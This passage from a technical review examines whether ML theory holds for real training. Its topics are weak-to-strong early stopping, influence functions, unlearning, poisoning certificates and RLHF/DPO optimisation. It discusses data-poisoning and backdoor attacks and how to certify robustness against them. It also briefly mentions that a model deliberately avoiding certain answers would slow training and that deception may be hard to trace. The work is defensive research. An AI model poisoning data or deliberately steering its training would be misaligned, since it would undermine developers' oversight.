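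Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derived the student's error at every stopping time. As training time goes to infinity, this error converges to the teacher's error. At the best stopping time, it can be as low as the square of the teacher's error, with both measured relative to the size of the target, so if the teacher's error is 1%, the student's can be at best 0.01%.

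Their formulas also give the range of good stopping times. With 100 inputs, a purely quadratic target, and a teacher with 100³ (one million) units, the student learns the target by time 10⁶ and starts to copy most of the teacher's error only at about 10¹⁰, ignoring constants and logarithms. At a learning rate near one, the reference budget ends just as the student has learned the target, so a developer in this situation is at far greater risk of stopping too early than too late.

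The good stopping times depend on the target, though. If the target also contains a faint pattern of degree four, the student may take so long to learn it that by then it has copied the teacher's errors on the main pattern. In one such case with d inputs, the teacher's error is of order d⁻³, and the best student reaches d⁻⁵ instead of d⁻⁶. If the teacher can't represent the faint pattern, an early-stopped student may improve on the teacher's error by no more than a constant factor. Oliveira and Paquette assume without proof that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, and their simulations support this assumption.

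### Early stopping is not always essential

In these proofs, the student has to stop early because it trains on unlimited data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) removes that assumption. Its teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, and both train to full convergence without a regularization penalty. The student still outperforms its teacher if the number of teacher-labelled examples is in an intermediate range. With too few examples it misses much of the signal, and with too many it also reproduces the teacher's noise. The paper cites Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who similarly found that a language model's advantage over its teacher eventually disappeared as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew.

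Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, likewise say that early stopping is not strictly required in their finite-sample setting, although they use it when data are abundant. So the claim that converged students copy their teachers also depends on the amount of data. A student with limited data may do well even if it trains to convergence.

Another reason for doubt is that larger students in the GPT-4 experiments agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did, even without early stopping and despite having more capacity to copy those errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that other models' errors may be hard for pre-trained models to fit when data are limited.

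Whether a student surpasses its supervisor seems to depend heavily on pre-training. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of pre-training checkpoints from the Pythia and OLMo families and found that only later checkpoints surpassed their supervisors. The paper's theory predicts that a student improves at first and then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias, provided that pre-training has brought the student close enough to the right answer. For three example networks, the proof requires a starting point within 0.6° to 6.1° of the true direction. In simulations, about 50° was close enough, so the proof's constants are again very pessimistic. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), early stopping also helps a student keep pre-trained abilities that the supervisor's task doesn't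 use.

Developers can also discourage copying directly. Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. For large gaps, the term reduced the advantage of using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop, from 15 points to about 5. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that uses the teacher's internal activations to predict which of its labels are correct, and trains the student only on those.

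### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, training for longer can make a model much worse even though the labels are correct. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured the robust error, the error rate on test images that an attacker has altered within a fixed limit. This error fell until shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then rose, while the loss on the altered training images kept falling.

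| Dataset | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Training to the end raised robust error by as much as better methods had lowered it. TRADES, a widely used improvement on standard adversarial training, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, measured at an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. Standard adversarial training did as well as TRADES once they stopped it early.

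In adversarial training of a smaller network, the best L2 penalty gave a final robust error of 55.2%, compared with 46.9% for early stopping. The close relation between the two methods in convex problems evidently does not carry over to this setting. Adversarial training of a linear classifier provably converges to the robust maximum-margin direction, but this does not guarantee low robust error on test examples, because the margin is measured on the training examples.

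Early-stopped models seem to be better mainly because data is scarce. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that, without extra data, the best CIFAR-10 model appeared around pass 86 of 400. With 20 million additional images from a generative model, the best model came at the end, and short runs were worse. In weak-to-strong training, however, more data can increase the need to stop early, because every additional label comes from the same flawed supervisor.

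### What a developer needs to know to stop at the right time

People often conclude that early stopping helps only if one has trustworthy held-out data for deciding when to stop. This requirement is easy to meet in adversarial training. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, stopped when the robust error on them was lowest, and got a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the run's best checkpoint.

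To check performance on rare groups, a developer must also measure held-out accuracy on each group separately. On CelebA, the converged group-DRO model had a higher average test accuracy than the early-stopped one (94.7% against 91.8%) but a much lower accuracy on the worst group (41.1% against 88.3%). Choosing by average accuracy would have selected the converged model. Measuring accuracy by group requires knowing which group each held-out example belongs to and having enough examples from each group. An accuracy of 86% measured on 56 examples has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points.

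Weak-to-strong training is the hardest case because it lacks correct labels. Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that no amount of unlabelled data can replace them. They constructed two situations with the same inputs, supervisor's labels and trained student, where only the unknown truth differs. The student's squared error is higher than the supervisor's in the first (4.25 versus 3.25) and lower in the second (8.25 versus 11.25). Without correct labels, any rule for deciding whether the student is better than the supervisor is wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations. If a converged student would copy its supervisor, deciding whether to stop early is the same as deciding whether the early-stopped student is better than the supervisor.

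The common conclusion is still somewhat too strong. In the example with a quadratic target, the latest good stopping time is about 10,000 times the earliest, so a rough guess would be enough. A student with limited data may not need to stop early at all. The required number of correct labels can also be small. Li and Cai found that the number needed to choose among several supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student's representation. A developer might therefore need only a small set of carefully checked answers, as long as people can still check answers at the level where the student is supposed to surpass them.

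## Do data attribution, unlearning and robustness certificates hold for real networks?

If a model gives a harmful answer, its developer may want to find the training examples responsible and remove their effect. The developer may also want proof that an attacker who corrupted a few examples could not have changed the model's answers. Methods exist for all three tasks, but their derivations assume that training has converged, that the network is linear in its weights or that it is infinitely wide. Researchers can test attribution and unlearning by retraining the model without those examples, so these methods can be useful even when their assumptions are false. A robustness certificate covers every attack up to a given size, usually too many to test, so it can be trusted only if its assumptions hold.

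### The influence formula

Retraining a model without each training example in turn would take far too much compute. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Researchers have since used them to study how language models with 52 billion weights generalise, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*.

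Let L be the average loss over N training examples and ℓ_k the loss on example k. Subtracting εℓ_k from L gives the example less weight, and ε = 1/N removes it. At the minimum of the new loss the gradient is zero, so ∇L(w) = ε∇ℓ_k(w). Differentiating both sides at ε = 0 gives H dw/dε = ∇ℓ_k, where H is the Hessian of L. Removing the example should therefore change the weights by about

$$\Delta w \approx \frac{1}{N}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k(w^*)$$

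where w* is the minimum of L. To predict the effect on a behaviour, one multiplies Δw by the gradient of an output that measures it, such as the log-probability of the harmful answer.

The derivation needs w* to be a minimum and H to have an inverse. Real networks usually violate both conditions. Even in the toy model with inputs (1, 2), H has no inverse because the loss is flat along the direction (2, −1).

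### A model stopped halfway

A model with a single weight w shows what happens when training stops early. Its loss on an example with target y is ½(w − y)², and it is trained on 99 examples with target 1 and one outlier with target 101. At convergence, w is the mean target, 2. Without the outlier it would be 1, so removing the outlier changes w by −1. The curvature is 1, so the formula estimates this change as (2 − 101)/100 = −0.99, which is almost right.

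Now let w start at 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, so that each step halves the distance to its endpoint. After one step, w is 1. Without the outlier, it would have been 0.5, so the true effect of removing the outlier is −0.5, but the formula gives (1 − 101)/100 = −1.

| Steps | Weight | True effect of removal | Influence formula | Unrolled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.51 |
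| 2 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −1.00 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 1.94 | −0.97 | −0.99 | −0.96 |
| no limit | 2 | −1 | −0.99 | −0.99 |

The last column comes from a method described below. At every step, the formula gives roughly the outlier's eventual effect, although after one step the outlier has had only half that effect.

In a direction with curvature h, plain gradient descent with learning rate η needs more than 1/(ηh) steps to cover most of the distance to the minimum. A million steps at a learning rate of 0.0004 are enough for directions with curvature well above 0.0025. A fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 is enough only for directions with curvature well above 10, so the formula could greatly overstate an example's effect in all other directions.

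### Damping and unrolling

The usual fix is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, adding λ to the curvature in every direction. Practitioners also replace H with an approximation that never has negative curvature. Damping makes the matrix invertible and shrinks the predicted effect most in low-curvature directions, where training is least complete. But no single λ is right throughout training. In the one-weight model, λ = 1 gives the correct −0.5 after one step but still gives −0.5 at convergence, where the true effect is −1.

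Unrolled differentiation drops the assumption of a minimum and follows the effect of the removal through training. For full-batch gradient descent, the estimated change r in the weights starts at zero and follows

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, r_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\nabla \ell_k(w_t)$$

The first term carries forward the effect so far, reduced by the curvature, and the second adds the effect of the current step. In the one-weight model, this estimate stays within 0.01 of the true effect. It also doesn't require inverting the curvature, so in a direction with zero curvature the contributions add up, whereas the influence formula would divide by zero.

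Unrolling can also account for the learning-rate schedule and when the model saw an example, as Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. The exact version takes a lot of compute for long runs, so they developed an approximation called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments, treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each, and replaces each segment's steps with one calculation much like the influence formula.

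Mlodozeniec and colleagues then proved that the unrolled estimate converges to the influence formula as training continues, apart from a possible component in directions where the loss is flat. The loss needn't be convex or have a unique minimum. The theorem has other conditions, though:

- The learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, which excludes a fixed learning rate.
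- Training must end at a local minimum. At a saddle point the estimate diverges.
- Gradient flow must approach the minima fast enough, and the non-zero curvatures there must not be arbitrarily small.
- The removed example's gradient must have no component in the flat directions.

The theorem gives no convergence rate, and the schedules it permits converge at very different speeds. A learning rate of 0.1/k at step k meets the first condition, but over a million steps these rates add up to only 1.4, which would leave about 24% of the starting distance in a direction with curvature 1. A learning rate of 0.1/k^0.6 also qualifies, and its sum of 63 would leave almost none.

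In an experiment on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 90% late in training and was higher for smaller steps. This supports the theorem, but the experiment compared the estimates only with each other, so it doesn't show that either predicts the result of retraining.

### How well do the estimates predict retraining?

Training is random, so two runs on the same data give different models. Removing one example from a large dataset usually changes the outcome less than a new random seed does. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this noise explains some of the poor results in earlier tests on single examples. The standard test now removes large random groups of examples.

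Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, tested their improved influence functions by retraining models on 100 random halves of the training data, with several seeds for each half. For GPT-2, a small language model, they fine-tuned 1,000 copies. They then measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs on 100 test inputs. The correlation was around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged the predictions from several trained models.

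If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.5 means the method correctly predicts which of two random halves gives the higher output about 67% of the time, and a correlation of 0.6 means about 71%. Both rates are far better than chance, but not good enough to blame a particular document for a model's behaviour.

Much of the error came from how researchers compute the inverse. A common method builds up H⁻¹ by repeated small corrections, and stopping after J rounds at step size a acts roughly like adding damping of 1/(aJ). A thousand rounds at a step size of 0.1 would add 0.01, which is far larger than a curvature of 0.00001. Wang and colleagues found that low-curvature directions matter a great deal for accuracy, and they sped up the calculation so that a few hundred rounds were enough. On an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the averaged score was 0.6, compared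 with 0.25 for a popular shortcut that assumes a simplified form for H. So an influence estimate can fail because its own calculation is unfinished, even if the network has converged.

### A controlled test on language models

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to finding the few examples behind one behaviour, which is a different task from predicting the effect of random halves. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained each again after removing every sentence they could find with a chosen property. They kept only test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property.

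| Property | Highest share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there is" or "there are" | 86% |
| Word order in certain questions | 51% |
| Words such as "any" that need a negation | 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

An ordinary keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on everything else.

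Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, a sentence about a boy hurting his knee could help the model learn which pronoun fits in a question about "himself". For facts, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. A developer who deleted only sentences that state an unwanted fact might therefore leave much of the supporting text in place.

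Sindlinger and colleagues used only one architecture and one random seed, and searched only a sample of about 5 million sentences. Their filters missed some relevant text, and filtering lowered accuracy on facts by less than 4 percentage points, which left 52 usable facts for one model and 261 for the other. The rankings in the table compare influence on a correct sentence with influence on a nearly identical wrong one. Using the correct sentence alone wasn't enough for reflexives or for words such as "any".

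They also didn't retrain without the top ten sentences, so the test measures relevance rather than the effect of removing them. They chose properties that a model plausibly learns from particular sentences. A tendency to deceive might come from many kinds of text, which would make it harder to trace and to test this way.

### TRAK

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the trained network with its linear approximation. For a classifier with two classes, the output f is the log-odds of the correct label. TRAK takes the gradient of f for every training example and compresses it by random projection to a vector φ of manageable length. Compressing to 4,096 numbers changes the dot product of two unit-length gradients by only about 0.016 on average. Attribution then becomes a problem in logistic regression, where the effect of training example i on a test input x is approximately

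$$\phi(x)^\top\,(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

Here Φ contains the vectors of all the training examples, and p_i is the probability the model gives to the correct label of example i. An example that the model already fits with near certainty has almost no influence. TRAK averages the result over several trained models.

The dot products of these gradients form an NTK, but TRAK computes this kernel at the final weights, so it doesn't matter if the kernel changed during training. TRAK assumes only that retraining on slightly different data would lead to similar features, which is much weaker than assuming infinite width.

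Wang and colleagues found that TRAK predicted the results of retraining less well than their improved influence functions in most settings. They left TRAK out of the GPT-2 test because no public implementation was available. TRAK's linear approximation is a reason to try the method, but justifying its use requires retraining tests like these.

### Unlearning by linearisation

Unlearning methods try to turn a trained model into the one that training without certain data would have produced. The simplest version adds the predicted change Δw to the weights. This works poorly for large removals, because the removed examples also contributed to the curvature. In the one-weight model, when a fraction q of the data is removed, the formula gives only a fraction 1 − q of the true change. The error is 1% for removing 1% of the data and 50% for removing half.

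Linearisation offers a better method. If the network is linear in its weights and the loss is the squared error, then the loss is quadratic, and a single Newton step on the remaining data (minus the inverse curvature times the gradient) gives exactly the weights that retraining without the deleted data would give. A small penalty on the weights ensures that the inverse exists. For a network in the kernel regime, this would guarantee that the deleted data's effect is gone.

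The guarantee fails when the features depend on the weights. Suppose the one-weight model predicts w² instead of w. Trained on all 100 examples, it predicts 2, with w = 1.414. Retraining without the outlier would bring the prediction to 1. The Newton step for the linearised model moves w to 1.061, where the linearised prediction is 1 but the actual model predicts 1.125, so an eighth of the outlier's effect remains. A developer could repeat the step, but each repetition makes the method more like ordinary retraining.

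Early stopping causes a different error. In the earlier example, the model that predicts w had taken one step, to w = 1. Adding the influence formula's change moves the weight to 0. The Newton step on the remaining data leaves it at 1, because 1 is already the best fit to the other 99 examples. Retraining for the same single step gives 0.5. The influence formula and the Newton step give nearly the same result at a minimum, but away from one they can give different estimates of the model without the removed data.

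Fine-tuning is the most promising case for linearised unlearning because it can stay close to the kernel regime, as Malladi and colleagues found. Even then, a developer should compare the result with a retrained model before relying on it, and that comparison covers only the behaviours it measures. Unlearning also requires knowing which data to remove, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that attribution errors could lead developers to remove the wrong examples.

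### Certificates against poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, an attacker changes part of the training data to make the model fail. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size could alter a particular prediction. This is hard to prove because every possible change leads to a different training run.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by taking width to infinity. An infinitely wide network trained with a suitable loss learns the same classifier as a support vector machine (SVM) that uses the NTK as its measure of similarity. An SVM is a maximum-margin classifier that tolerates some errors. Training one is a convex problem, so the KKT conditions describe its solution exactly. Finding the worst attack then becomes an optimisation problem with linear constraints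 and some binary variables, which standard software can solve. The prediction is certified if the worst possible score still has the right sign.

They applied this to graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers that cite one another. Their certificates cover small changes to the items' features, including those made in backdoor attacks, where the attacker also alters the test input. The method bounds the similarities instead of computing them exactly, so it may fail to certify safe predictions when the changes are larger.

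*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) removed that looseness for attacks that change labels. In one test, two classes of papers had ten labelled examples each, and the attacker could flip one of the 20 labels. For the best graph network, 79.1% of test predictions were both correct and certified, compared with 22.7% for an ordinary network that ignored the links between papers. All of these results describe infinitely wide networks.

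Both papers bound the gap between the SVM's output and that of a network whose narrowest layer has w units. With high probability, the gap is at most a constant times ln w/√w. If the constant is one, the bound is 0.13 at a width of 4,096 and 0.014 at a width of one million. A certificate carries over from the SVM to the network only if the worst-case score is further from zero than this bound, but the certificates require only that the score has the right sign.

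If a real network isn't wide enough, an attack could change a prediction that the SVM's certificate covers. Sabanayagam and colleagues call the certificate incomplete in this case, which understates the problem, because an incomplete certificate misses some safe predictions but never covers an unsafe one. The bound also assumes NTK scaling, so it doesn't apply to networks trained with muP. Researchers could check the smallest attacks directly by training real networks on the poisoned data, since flipping one of 20 labels gives only 20 possible datasets.

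Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, extended exact certificates from a few hundred training examples to CIFAR-10. They regularised the SVM so strongly that every training example gets the same weight, whatever its label. With two classes, each example then counts as a vote for its own label, weighted by its similarity to the test input. If the votes are 3, 3, 2, 2 and −1, the total is 9. Flipping the first label lowers the total to 3, and also flipping the second lowers it to −3, so the prediction survives any single flip, but two flips can change it.

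On CIFAR-10, some predictions remained certified after 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training data, while an earlier method certified none beyond 500. But the certified network is linear, with one hidden layer, and takes its features from a separate network trained without labels. In the infinite-width limit, the similarity in such a network is, up to constants, the dot product of the two feature vectors. A developer could compute these votes directly and deploy them as the classifier. The certificate would then hold exactly, with no assumption about width, but it would cover only this simple classifier and would assume that the features are clean.

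Certificates also exist for ordinary finite networks, but they are weak. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, a method that tracks how far poisoned data could move the weights gives useless bounds after a few training iterations, especially with more than two classes.

A more practical approach splits the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each and takes a majority vote. Flipping a label can affect only one network. If 700 of 1,000 networks vote for one class and 200 for the runner-up, changing the result takes at least 250 flips. On CIFAR-10, voting alone gave a certified median of 173 flips with 1,000 parts. Using the infinite-width certificates inside each part raised the median to 219 with 10 parts. All the networks in this comparison were infinitely wide. The voting argument also works for real networks of any width and training length, but the improvement to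 219 depends on the infinite-width limit.

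## Does preference training reach the optimum its derivation assumes?

To turn a pre-trained language model into an assistant, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to these comparisons, so that it gives higher scores to the answers people prefer. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the starting model.

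The optimization problem in preference training has an exact solution, and much of the theory starts from it. But real reinforcement-learning stages last only about a thousand steps, so they may stop well short of that solution, which in some cases is an advantage.

### The exact optimum

For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability of answer y, π₀(y) its probability under the starting model and r(y) its reward. RLHF maximises

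$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero at the start and grows as the policy moves away. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Combining the two sums under one logarithm gives

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

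where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it is smallest when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore the starting probability times the exponential of reward over β, rescaled.

Suppose there are three possible answers, and the best one is very unlikely at first:

| β | Best answer (reward 1, starts at 0.1%) | Mediocre answer (reward 0.5, starts at 49.9%) | Bad answer (reward 0, starts at 50%) |
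|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 62.1% | 37.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 90.4% | 7.4% |
| 0.1 | 22.8% | 76.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.0001% |

A policy can therefore be exactly optimal and still give the best answer less than a quarter of the time.

### A rare best answer can take very long to find

Policy-gradient methods, the standard way to train the policy, change an answer's score in proportion to its current probability multiplied by how far its reward, minus the penalty, exceeds the average. A rare answer's score therefore barely changes, however good the answer is.

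In the example with β = 0.05, a separate score for each answer, exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the mediocre answer has a probability of 99.8% after 1,400 steps, the length of Instella-MoE's reinforcement-learning stage. The best answer's probability has fallen from 0.1% to about 0.01%, although at the optimum it is 97.8%. It reaches 50% only after roughly 18,000 steps. The average reward doubles in the first 1,400 steps and then levels off, so training would look finished.

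*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. The theorem covers gradient flow without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the example above takes about 83,000 steps. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer a reward of 0, the example would take only about 680 steps, so an error in the reward can speed up training.

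A similar effect appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. In some experiments, however, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed. A model that deliberately avoided certain answers would create the same difficulty.

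### Accurate rewards that barely differ

Training can also be slow because the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy usually produces. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this with reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over answers sampled from the policy. Reward variance doesn't depend on accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. If three answers deserve rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, a reward model that scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 ranks them perfectly, but the variance of its scores is 2,500 times lower than that of the deserved rewards.

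With rewards between −1 and 1 and any β up to 10, their theorem says that raising the expected reward on a prompt by γ takes a time of at least

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{1-e^{-\gamma/9}}{8L^2J^2}\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$$

Var is the reward variance at the start, averaged over the training prompts, L is the maximum answer length in tokens, and J is the greatest sensitivity of the network's outputs to its weights during the run. If the variance is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

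The constants make the bound far too small to predict the length of a real run. With γ = 0.1, answers of up to 512 tokens, J = 1 and a variance of 0.1, the minimum is about 10⁻⁸ units of time. At a learning rate of one millionth, that is a hundredth of one step of plain gradient descent. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, so even this finite-time result relies on a limit. Gradient flow is a fairly mild assumption when learning rates are this low, but exact gradients are a stronger one because real training estimates them from sampled answers.

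The experiments therefore have to show whether the effect matters in practice. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, using a strong existing reward model as the "true" reward. They compared it with five reward models trained on its labels, and with a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but squeezed the scores together. After they put all the rewards on a common scale, four of the seven looked like this:

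| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on no answers from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow.

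The cube-root formula alone can't explain the observed gap, because it predicts less than a twofold difference for variances of 0.630 and 0.111. The experiments support the direction of the effect but not the exponent. The effect also had limits, and in longer runs with a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

Further tests used public reward models of up to 8 billion weights and policies of up to 3 billion. Different reward models worked best for different policies. The reward model with the highest variance gave the largest gain in its own score for every policy, but it was too inaccurate to produce a matching gain in the true reward.

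Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that multiplying all the rewards by a constant, an obvious remedy, did not change the trends. They point out that it also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimates. GRPO, a widely used training method, divides the rewards for each prompt by their spread. Ge and Liang (2026) proved in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that this improves the convergence rate under mild conditions, but with a 7-billion-weight model they could not distinguish the normalisation schemes statistically.

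### How DPO uses the same optimum

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Its derivation solves the formula for the optimum for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of preference data, sets the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b at σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Because Z is the same for both answers, it cancels. Putting the policy in place of π* gives a loss for each comparison in which somebody chose a over b:

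$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right)$$

Developers can minimise this loss by ordinary gradient descent on a fixed set of comparisons. The result equals the RLHF optimum if the policy can represent any set of probabilities, the data are enough to determine how often people prefer each answer, and training reaches the minimum.

The second condition often fails because each pair has only one label. If a beat b in their only comparison, the ratio of π(a) to π(b) keeps growing during training, like the weights of a classifier on separable data. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues in which the rewards implied by DPO tend to infinity and even preferred answers can end up with almost no probability. The strength of the learned preference then depends on when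 training stops, which for Instella-MoE was after about 440 updates.

Guarantees that training approaches a good solution can also be limited to a small region around the starting weights. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a DPO-like method that collects new comparisons as it trains. For a simple class of policies, the paper could guarantee a well-shaped objective only within a distance of about 0.174/β from the starting weights. Within that region, the policy's implied probability that people prefer one answer to another is always below 59%. With an extra penalty, the paper proves convergence over a larger region.

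### Failures that more training does not fix

Real policies have far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so they can't represent every set of probabilities over those answers. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can, as a result, learn the reverse of people's preferences, even with unlimited data and an exactly minimized loss.

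Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three answers, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single weight θ that gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, so all three are equally likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. People usually prefer the first, so DPO raises θ, which also lowers the probability of the second answer, the best of the three. With β = 5, θ ends at 0.2 and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.94. RLHF with the correct reward would instead lower θ to about −0.11 and raise the average to 2.04. Training DPO for longer wouldn't help, because the error comes from which pairs people compared and what the policy can represent. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding auxiliary variables to the DPO loss.

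Yang and colleagues describe a failure that begins with the starting model. At the optimum,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose people prefer response a to response b, with a reward difference of 1, but the starting model is a thousand times more likely to produce b. With β = 0.1, the optimal model is about 22 times more likely to produce a than b. With β = 0.2, the optimal model is still nearly seven times more likely to produce b than a.

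They conclude that DPO and RLHF then optimise fundamentally different objectives. For an unrestricted policy and unlimited data, this doesn't follow from their equations, because the DPO minimum satisfies the same formula as the RLHF optimum. Both methods would leave b more likely. The mistake is to assume that the optimum always agrees with people's preferences. Where it doesn't, the remedy is a smaller β, a better starting model or an explicit constraint such as the one Yang and colleagues add.

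They also argue that DPO can get stuck before a becomes more likely than b, because its gradient weakens as the ratio improves. This is a finite-time problem, and its size depends on β. By the time the two answers are equally likely, the factor σ in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.33 if β = 0.1, which is hardly an obstacle, but to 0.001 if β = 1.

Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting a multiplier that sets the penalty for exceeding the limit. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that standard methods guarantee convergence only for the average over all training steps, but developers deploy the model from the last step.

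The simplest example has two numbers, x and y, where x takes gradient steps to increase xy and y takes gradient steps to decrease it. The solution is (0, 0). After 1,400 steps of size 0.01, the pair has circled the solution twice and is 7% further away than at the start. The average of all the points it visited is 90% closer than the start. Li and colleagues modified the updates to use a prediction of the next gradient, and proved that the final model then converges if the policy is unrestricted. For realistic policies, they proved convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum.

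### When preferred answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the preferred and rejected answers' probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The lost probability moves to other answers, which may include ones that mean the opposite of the preferred answer.

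They demonstrated this with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

A language model scores each possible next word by comparing the word's vector with a vector for the text so far. DPO moves the text vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and the remaining direction may point towards an unrelated word. Suppose the word vectors are just numbers, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then +1, which points towards "Yes". Moving the text vector by 3 in that direction has this effect:

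| | "Yes" | "No" | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|
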